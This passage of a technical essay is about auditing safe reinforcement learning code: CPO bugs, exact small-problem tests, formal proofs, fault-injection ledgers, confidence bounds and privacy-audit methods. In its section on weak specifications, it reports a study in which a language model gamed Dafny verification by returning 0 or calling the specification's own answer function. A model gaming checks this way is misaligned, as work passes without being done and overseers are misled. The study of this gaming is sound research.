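A program that divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation, as FSRL does by default, can fail this test because c grows while b does not. A program can also fail if it ignores cost gradients below a fixed cutoff. The test works best when the cost is close to the limit, since a program whose cost is far below the limit may take a plain reward step in both cases. The auditor should supply the advantages directly, because a critic network that first had to learn the larger costs would make different errors for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

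OmniSafe's unit mismatch passes this test, because both of the mismatched quantities grow by the same factor. For a program that limits the episode cost, a second test doubles the episode length:

```
x3 = update(reward_adv, cost_adv, 2*ep_cost, 2*limit,
            episode_length = 2*T)
check that x1 and x3 agree
```

The cost per step is unchanged, so the policy needs the same correction. In OmniSafe, however, c doubles while b stays the same. With δ = 0.01 and s = 1, doubling c from −0.1 to −0.2 changes B from 0.01 to −0.02, and the program then ignores the limit.

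After the tenfold scaling, a Lagrangian method should eventually reach the same policy, with λ one-tenth as large, but at a different speed. If λ starts at zero, the written rule's first step is ten times larger. Because λ multiplies costs that are also ten times larger, the penalty is 100 times as strong. Adam's first step stays the same, so the penalty is ten times as strong. To restore the original behavior, a user would have to divide the learning rate by 100 for the written rule and by 10 for Adam.

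### An exact answer for two states

The earlier two-weight problem tests only the formulas for CPO's step. A two-state problem also tests how the program turns advantages into gradients.

Let states A and B be equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. In each state, the agent can act or wait. Acting earns a reward of 1 in both states, but it also incurs a cost of 1 in A. Waiting earns nothing and costs nothing. If the agent acts with probability p in A and q in B, its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is

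100 × ½ × p = 50p

With a limit of 25, the best policy always acts in B and acts half the time in A. The agent's actions don't affect which states it visits, so CPO's surrogate predicts the change in cost exactly. Any difference between the predicted and true cost must come from the program.

The test needs no random sampling. For p = 0.48 and q = 0.5, a batch of 100 steps can contain 24 steps in A where the agent acts and 26 where it waits, plus 25 of each in B. The cost advantages in A are 0.52 for acting and −0.48 for waiting, and both are zero in B. The policy has one adjustable weight per state.

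The table gives p, q and the cost after one update, with δ = 0.01 and a line search that multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failure.

| Program | From (0.48, 0.50), cost 24 | From (0.52, 0.50), cost 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.50, 0.58), cost 24.8 | (0.50, 0.60), cost 25.0 |
| Factor 1/(1 − γ) missing | (0.55, 0.57), cost 27.5 | (0.42, 0.50), cost 21.0 |
| Wrong sign in ν | (0.50, 0.52), cost 24.9 | No change, cost 26 |

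On the left, even the correct program has to shorten its step once, because the linear approximation makes the full step slightly too long and the step's predicted cost of 25.001 fails the check. An auditor should therefore allow for small differences, but the faulty results differ by enough to recognize. A program with both faults never uses the formula for ν, so it gives the results in the second row.

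The same steps are correct for a program that limits the episode cost, if the auditor uses 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 250. The starting costs are then 240 and 260. Repeating the update with exact data should bring the policy close to (0.5, 1).

### Failed steps and changed limits

The last row of the specification sheet needs its own test, because a line search may rarely fail in a short run. The auditor can force a failure by replacing the KL divergence in the line search with a value that is always too large:

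```
old = copy(policy.weights)
replace the KL value in the line search with 1
update(policy, batch)
check that policy.weights equals old
check that the log records a failed step
```

The constant 1 must replace the KL divergence only in the line search, because the program also derives the matrix H from the KL divergence, and a constant would make H zero. Repeating the test with NaN instead of 1 shows how the program handles invalid numbers.

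If the policy is over the safety limit and every update fails, training can continue indefinitely without improving it. The specification should therefore state how many failures in a row the user will accept before training stops.

The two-state problem can also show whether the update uses a new limit. Starting from a cost of 24, the auditor lowers the limit from 25 to 10 with the library's function and repeats the update from the same weights. The excess rises from −1 to 14, which is more than any permitted step can remove. The program should therefore only reduce cost, which gives (0.38, 0.50). If it takes the same step as before, the update is still using the old limit. This test is more reliable than reading the setting back, because the update may read its limit from a different variable, as in FSRL.

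### Declaring the type of constraint

A library can build part of the specification sheet into its code. In MASA-Safe-RL, a safe reinforcement learning library, an environment can declare its constraint type, and a monitoring wrapper copies that type into the record of every step (*Source code for masa.common.wrappers*). If the environment declares no constraint, the wrapper stops with an error that names classes the user could add, such as CumulativeCostEnv and StepWiseProbabilisticEnv.

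This prevents a user of the wrapper from monitoring an environment with no declared constraint. It also makes it harder to confuse different kinds of limit. A limit of 25 makes sense for a cumulative cost but not for a probability, and anyone reading the records later can see which kind applied. A name such as CumulativeCostEnv still doesn't specify whether the sum is discounted or which policies contribute to an average.

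The declared type also doesn't guarantee that the recorded cost is correct. If the function that reports the constraint's measurements fails, the monitor catches the error and records an empty entry. Another wrapper in the same file treats a missing cost as zero, and so does FSRL's collector.

That second wrapper can also change the cost. It is meant for rules that the library tracks with an automaton, a small machine whose state q records how close the agent is to breaking the rule. MASA-Safe-RL's *Wrappers* gives the new cost as

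c + γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

where Φ assigns a number to each automaton state and q′ is the next state. In a discounted sum, the added terms cancel except at the start and the end. In a plain sum they do not. With one of the built-in choices of Φ, a state one step away from a violation has the value 9. If γ = 0.99 and the agent stays in that state, each step adds −0.09. A program that summed these entries over 1,000 steps would report an episode cost of −90 when the true cost was zero. The default setting leaves the cost unchanged, so this affects only users who turn the option on.

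### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case, including those an auditor would not think to test. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof, so it catches any mistake in the argument.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) uses the proof assistant Coq to prove that two classical algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to an optimal policy. Value iteration is also the usual way to compute a shield's probabilities, but here it computes expected discounted rewards. One round of value iteration, applied to two different sets of values, reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, at most 37% of the difference remains after 100 rounds. Repeated rounds therefore approach a single set of values, which *CertRL* proves are those of the optimal policy. It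 also proves that n rounds give the best possible value for a task with exactly n steps.

These theorems apply to tasks with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and no cost limit. CPO must learn from samples and usually handles continuous states. Vajjha and colleagues leave both constraints and learning from samples to future work. Their proofs also use exact real numbers, so they do not cover rounding errors. A fast implementation with matrix operations would need a further proof that those operations match the definitions.

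Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, carried a safety proof all the way from a model of a robot to machine code. In their example, a robot is at distance D from an obstacle, has a top speed of V and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may drive only if

D ≥ T × V

and otherwise has to stop. At a top speed of 0.5 m/s with 0.2 s between decisions, it needs at least 0.1 m of free space. The proof shows that the robot never drives into the obstacle.

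The finished program treats the robot's main controller, which could be a learned policy, as untrusted. It checks each proposed action against the verified rule and stops the robot if the action fails the check. It also checks whether the sensor readings are consistent with the physical model. To account for rounding, it replaces each real number with an interval of machine numbers that contains it. A verified compiler produces the final code. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on ordinary robot hardware.

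This is strong evidence for an action filter, but it doesn't cover training or average costs. The proof also assumes that the physical world behaves like the model. The program can detect some departures from the model, but the safety theorem doesn't cover what happens after them. Users also have to trust about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof assistants, a handwritten parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the separation of the untrusted controller's memory.

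Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it crash, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could cause a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs.

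The proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 specified entry points in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A proof of this kind would not detect the silent gaps in a safe reinforcement learning library. A wrong sign on CPO's cost multiplier causes no crash or assertion failure, so a theorem that the program never crashes could be true of the faulty code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs in general rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To rule them out, the specification has to describe the correct result. OpenNET reports an example from the same project, in which Claude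 proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

Someone still has to read and approve such a specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small trusted program could check. But the proofs rely on about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor's behavior, and an error in those lines could make a correct proof irrelevant. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

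An auditor should also list what a proof assumes. The proof assistant Lean accepts without proof any statement that a programmer declares as an axiom. The Ethereum Foundation's review of the Lean proofs for the virtual machine SP1 therefore lists what the developers assumed alongside what they proved.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A program can satisfy its specification perfectly and still be useless. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check code against a specification. The model's average reward on new tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. (This is slightly different from the share of programs that passed, because code that compiled but failed verification also earned some reward.)

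Some programs passed verification without solving their tasks, which Tan calls specification hacking. In one task, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the correct answer, and the model's program called that function. The verifier worked correctly in both cases because the programs met their specifications.

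Tan inspected only five logged tasks at each checkpoint, so the thesis does not show how much of the improvement came from such programs. After Tan filtered out tasks with weak or revealing specifications, the reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The filter also removed easy tasks, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Both problems could occur in an audit of CPO. If the specification requires only that each policy change be small, a program could meet it by never changing the policy. And if the auditor copies the formula for ν from the code into the specification, the code will pass even if the formula has the wrong sign.

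One way to find a weak specification is to check whether it rejects wrong answers. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with input-output pairs that a program could never produce. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a weak specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. It would accept 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. The share of impossible pairs that a specification rejects measures how much it rules out.

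Huang and colleagues treat the program's outputs as correct, which an auditor cannot do. The two-state problem avoids this assumption because its correct answers are calculated by hand. The four wrong results in its table can therefore be used to test a specification for CPO. Each row below adds a condition to those in the rows above it.

| Condition on the new policy | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|
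| KL divergence of at most 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Predicted cost of at most 25 | 2 of 4 |
| At least 75% of the reward gain of the best step that meets both conditions | 4 of 4 |

The full specification accepts both correct results. The third condition allows for the line search, which reduces the gain in one result to about 80% of the maximum. The specification still needs a separate rule for policies so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring the predicted cost down to 25. That rule should require the largest possible reduction in cost.

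## Testing a guarantee by running the program

Tests on small problems can show that a single update is correct, but you have to run the whole program to check whether a full training run supplies that update with the right data and whether the finished policy stays within its limit.

### Injecting faults between environment and trainer

The trainer, the code that collects experience and updates the policy, often runs in a different process or on a different machine from the environment. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted the data that pass between the two and tested which checks detected the corruption.

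They trained PPO on four simulated tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher (a robot arm pushing an object to a goal). Each faulty run had one of up to 23 faults. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the previous step's value or with a value from another environment. Others rounded numbers, clipped actions, invented or removed the end of an episode, reported a time limit as a termination, or skipped a step and filled in its result. Two further faults affected only the trainer's log. A fault changed a single value, 1% of values or all of them (on Pendulum also 0.1% and 10%). They ran each setting with three seeds.

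The simplest check tested whether the logged return rose by a set amount during training. When a fault changed at most 10% of values, this check caught no more than one faulty run in ten on any task. A second check compared the final return with those of ten fault-free runs and flagged differences of more than three standard deviations. It caught at most 21% of faulty runs unless every value was wrong.

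| Task | Runs caught by the first check when every value was wrong | Median change in final return from one wrong value | Standard deviation across fault-free seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43% | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 48% | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 33% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Catch rates are low because one wrong value usually changes the result about as much as a new seed does, or less (see the last two columns), so the fault looks like ordinary variation.

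Testing the finished policies revealed few faults that the learning curves had missed. Gou and Lu ran all 1,060 final policies for 50 episodes each on a clean environment. Of the 728 policies whose training data had been corrupted but whose learning curves passed both checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free policies. Most of these faults therefore did little harm to the policy, although the final weights differed from those of the matching fault-free run in 888 of 900 cases.

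The log could still be badly wrong. When a fault set every reward to zero, the logged return was 0, which is the best possible score on Pendulum and Pusher. The policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on Pendulum.

A step ledger was the check that worked. One wrapper records what the environment receives and returns at each step, another records what the trainer sends and receives, and a program compares the two records. The ledger caught all 585 faulty runs in which Gou and Lu used it (on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher) and located the first wrong value in each. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. The detection result is partly true by definition, since the faults are differences between the two records. The added training time, a median of 3% on Pendulum, is more informative. The records took up about 150 MB per run on Hopper.

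A simpler record of each episode's length and return, kept at the environment, revealed both log faults and most reward faults. It did not reveal faults in observations and actions, because these leave the length and return consistent.

Gou and Lu chose the faults themselves and tested only one trainer, on simulated tasks with frequent rewards. With sparse rewards, camera images or real robots, the same faults might damage the policy more. The ledger also can't detect an error inside the environment, because both sides then record the same wrong value.

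### Faults found in practice

Gymnasium 1.3 contained a fault of this kind. In the mode that restarts a finished environment within the same step, its episode counter for parallel environments dropped the first reward of every episode after the first one in each environment and reported the length as one step too short. Gou and Lu demonstrated this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then ends. The correct return is 15, but the counter logged 14 from the second episode on. Version 1.4 fixed the fault.

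Users had reported other examples in libraries for several agents:

| Software | Fault |
|---|---|
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | Converted one-dimensional continuous actions to whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Overwrote an episode's last observation with information from the reset |
| MAPPO's wrapper for SMACv2 | Trained on filler steps of dead agents as if they were real |
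| RLlib 2.53 | Logged one agent's return instead of the sum over several agents |

None of these raised an error. The list shows that the injected faults are realistic, but not how common they are.

### Extending the record to costs

The study injected faults into every field of the messages except the one for additional information, where many environments put the cost, so it injected none into costs.

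Errors in recording costs are probably more dangerous than errors in recording rewards. If a program loses a random fifth of all rewards, every policy's expected return shrinks by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. A cost limit is a fixed number, so losing costs changes which policies the program counts as compliant. Suppose a Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 25 loses a fifth of all costs and settles at a logged cost of 25. The multiplier λ then holds the true cost at 25/0.8 = 31.25, while the training curve looks the same as a correct program's.

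Some cost faults barely change the average cost. If each step receives the previous step's cost, the episode total loses only the last cost, but training attributes each cost to the wrong action. If two environments exchange their costs, the average across environments stays the same, but the cost advantages for both are wrong. An auditor can find these faults only by comparing costs at individual steps.

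The extended ledger needs these entries on each side:

```
environment: env id, episode, step, action applied, cost returned,
             cost missing?, terminated, truncated
trainer:     env id, episode, step, action sent, cost stored,
             terminated, truncated, policy version
```

The environment's wrapper should be innermost, because outer wrappers may rescale costs or replace a missing cost with zero. The separate entry for a missing cost exposes a misspelled name. If the program rescales costs on purpose, the comparison must use the same scale. The action entries also show whether an action filter's output reaches the robot unchanged.

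The limit applies to an average, so besides checking that individual steps match, the auditor should recompute the average episode cost for each round from the environment's record and compare it with the number used to update λ. The auditor can use the policy version to count how many past policies that number includes, and add up the costs of interrupted episodes to find how much cost it leaves out.

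To test the ledger, the auditor can set a single cost to zero before it reaches the trainer. The comparison should then report only that step.

### A confidence bound for a finished policy

Showing that the final policy is safe requires a separate test, even when the training record is correct. The tester freezes the policy by fixing the network weights and any running averages the program uses to normalize observations. The tester chooses the number of episodes in advance, starts each one from a fresh random state, runs it to its proper end, and adds up the costs the environment returns.

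Suppose a violation means an episode cost above 25, and 300 episodes contain none. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the 95% upper bound on the violation probability is about 1%. If p were any higher, a clean result would have a chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, n episodes without a violation give a bound of 3/n. With one violation in 300 episodes, the bound is 1.6%, and with three it is 2.6%.

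These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a safe default for yes-or-no results. The usual standard-error formula would give a bound of zero after 300 clean episodes, which is clearly too low.

The test has to bound the same quantity as the guarantee. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives bounds for several such quantities that hold for any cost distribution. A bound on the mean also needs a known maximum cost, because otherwise a very rare episode with an extremely high cost could raise the mean without appearing in the test. The table applies the paper's formulas to 300 episodes that all had zero cost, for a task where an episode can cost at most 1,000.

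| Quantity | 95% upper bound after 300 episodes with zero cost |
|---|---|
| Probability of an episode cost above 25 | 1.0% |
| 99th percentile of episode cost | 0 |
| Mean episode cost | 71 |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 707 |

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the mean, cannot establish from 300 zero-cost episodes that the mean cost is below 25. In this special case, a simple argument gives a tighter bound. At most 1% of episodes have any cost, and none can cost more than 1,000, so the mean is at most about 10. But costs normally vary, and then a tight bound on the mean can take a very large number of episodes. Hoeffding's inequality needs about 60,000 for a margin of 5.

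*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies from OmniSafe 0.5.0 in this way. The researchers trained one policy for each combination of task and algorithm, with a cost limit of 25, then froze it and ran it for 10,000 episodes. An episode failed if its cost exceeded 100 or the agent did not complete the task. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost above 100 | All failures | Upper bound | Result |
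|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| PointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

In the first row, the average cost in the test must have been at least 0.797 × 100 ≈ 80, more than three times the training limit. Each row comes from one training run, so the table describes these policies and is not a ranking of the algorithms.

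In the fourth row, the estimate is within 5% but the bound is not. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which tests 21 trained policies on 200 random situations per scenario, reports separately whether the estimate and the bound are within the limit. Only a bound within the limit supports the claim that a policy meets it. To pass this test with 200 trials and a limit of 5%, a policy can have at most four violations, so one with a true violation rate of 3% would pass only about 28% of the time. A policy that fails may still be safe, because failing shows only that the evidence is insufficient. The study tests each policy twice, once with its most probable action and once with sampled actions, because these are effectively different policies.

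All of these bounds assume independent episodes and a test environment that matches the real one. Robot trials can share a setup or an operator, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns, and 300 related trials may carry much less information than 300 independent ones. Even a small difference between environments can change the results substantially. When GS and colleagues added 5% noise to the observations in the Car task, the share of PPO-Lagrangian's episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 3.7% to 18.5%.

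### Choosing a policy and testing it

The 95% bound holds only for a policy that the tester picked before seeing the test results. Suppose a user has 20 saved policies, each with a true violation probability of 1.2%, and runs 300 episodes with each. Each policy has a 2.7% chance of finishing without a violation, but the chance that at least one does is 42%. A user who picks that policy and reports a bound of 1% is wrong, so this procedure gives a false bound 42% of the time instead of the promised 5% at most.

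One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the policies. With 0.25% for each of the 20, a clean result gives a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Vincent and colleagues use such a correction and show why it is needed with a simulated robot hand. The other remedy is to choose a policy using the first set of episodes and then run 300 new episodes with only that policy. This usually takes fewer episodes, because only one policy needs the second test.

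Seldonian algorithms build this separation into training. The framework comes from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), and its purpose is to let users state a constraint and a confidence level directly. A typical algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data into a set for training and a set for the safety test.
2. Use only the first set to find a candidate policy.
3. Use the second set to compute an upper bound on the candidate's cost. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

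*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies these steps to a language model, with expected harmfulness as the cost. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the algorithm finds the candidate, so wrong units or a wrong sign in the policy update would make candidates fail the safety test more often but would not invalidate the test. An error in the recorded costs would invalidate it.

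"No Solution Found" is a legitimate result, but developers who get it may be tempted to change a setting and repeat the test on the same data until a candidate passes. They are then choosing among policies again, and they need either new test data or a correction for the number of attempts. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) tests several given policies and returns the one with the highest estimated return among those that pass, so the number of candidates affects its guarantee too.

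### Audits of differential privacy

Differential privacy has the most developed practice of testing a mathematical guarantee by experiment. It limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a private algorithm M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (Neither is related to the ε and δ in CPO's bound.) The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on an update and adds random noise.

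An auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, then tries to tell the two groups apart. The guarantee is false if the rate of correct detections exceeds e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, applied this to a published algorithm whose claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.23. They trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabeled image. Their test flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not. After allowing for chance, ε had to be above 2.79. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

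The cause was a scaling error. When the code calculated how much one record could affect an update, it divided by the batch size one time too many, so it added far too little noise. The error resembles the unit mismatch in the libraries' CPO code.

Tramèr and colleagues also used separate models for selection and testing. They picked the image and the detection threshold using preliminary models, then discarded those models and trained new ones for the test.

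A more widespread gap is in how programs form batches of training data. The usual privacy proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut them into equal batches, which is faster, but still report the ε for Poisson sampling. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited 101 combinations of settings from two published studies and found a substantial gap in two-thirds of them. In the worst case, the reported ε was 3.00 and the measured one was at least 12.73, which raises the permitted ratio of detections to false alarms from about 20 to about 340,000 or more.

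Those figures are for the strongest attacker the guarantee covers. When Annamalai and colleagues audited trained models with a weaker attacker, who controlled only the target record, the measured ε stayed below the reported one in every setting, so this audit alone would have missed the gap. They also searched public code and found 290 files, or 2.6%, that form batches before shuffling them, a method that would leak even more in private training.

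Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, reached a similar conclusion by proof and developed a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale programs still use shuffling for efficiency. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyzes shuffling directly, so its theory matches what those programs do.

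Newer audits check the steps inside a program. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run an algorithm on one dataset and record every call to a function that adds noise. They then replay it on a dataset that differs in one record, using the same random numbers and the recorded noisy outputs. Everything outside those functions should stay the same, and the inputs to the functions should differ by no more than the code declares. The method found 13 violations across 12 open-source libraries. In one case, the program limited extreme values in the data but then used the original data by mistake. Unlike an audit of trained models, a replay identifies the call where the problem occurs.

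### What carries over to safety limits

Some privacy auditing practices also suit safe reinforcement learning. Privacy auditors separate selection from testing, use bounds that hold for a finite number of trials, and check internal quantities when the final output would reveal too little.

The replay method would need little change to test OmniSafe. An auditor could record one round of training and replay it with the same random numbers, but add a cost of 500 to an episode that was still running when the round ended. The added cost would change λ if the limit covered all costs, but it would not affect λ in OmniSafe because OmniSafe leaves unfinished episodes out of its logged cost.

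Differential privacy covers every pair of neighboring datasets, so one confirmed failure refutes it, and no number of passed tests can confirm it. A limit on expected cost, however, concerns an average over random episodes, so neither a single episode with a cost of 500 nor a search for the most dangerous starting state refutes it, unless the guarantee covers every episode. But a tester can sample episodes to estimate that average and confirm, with a stated confidence, that a frozen policy meets the limit.

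Privacy audits also work because the privacy claim is precise enough for an experiment to disprove. CPO's theorem usually isn't, because at common settings its bound is too loose for any experiment to contradict, however faulty the code. An experiment can test the stronger claim that users care about, that a particular policy's cost is below 25, and the result does not depend on the theorem.
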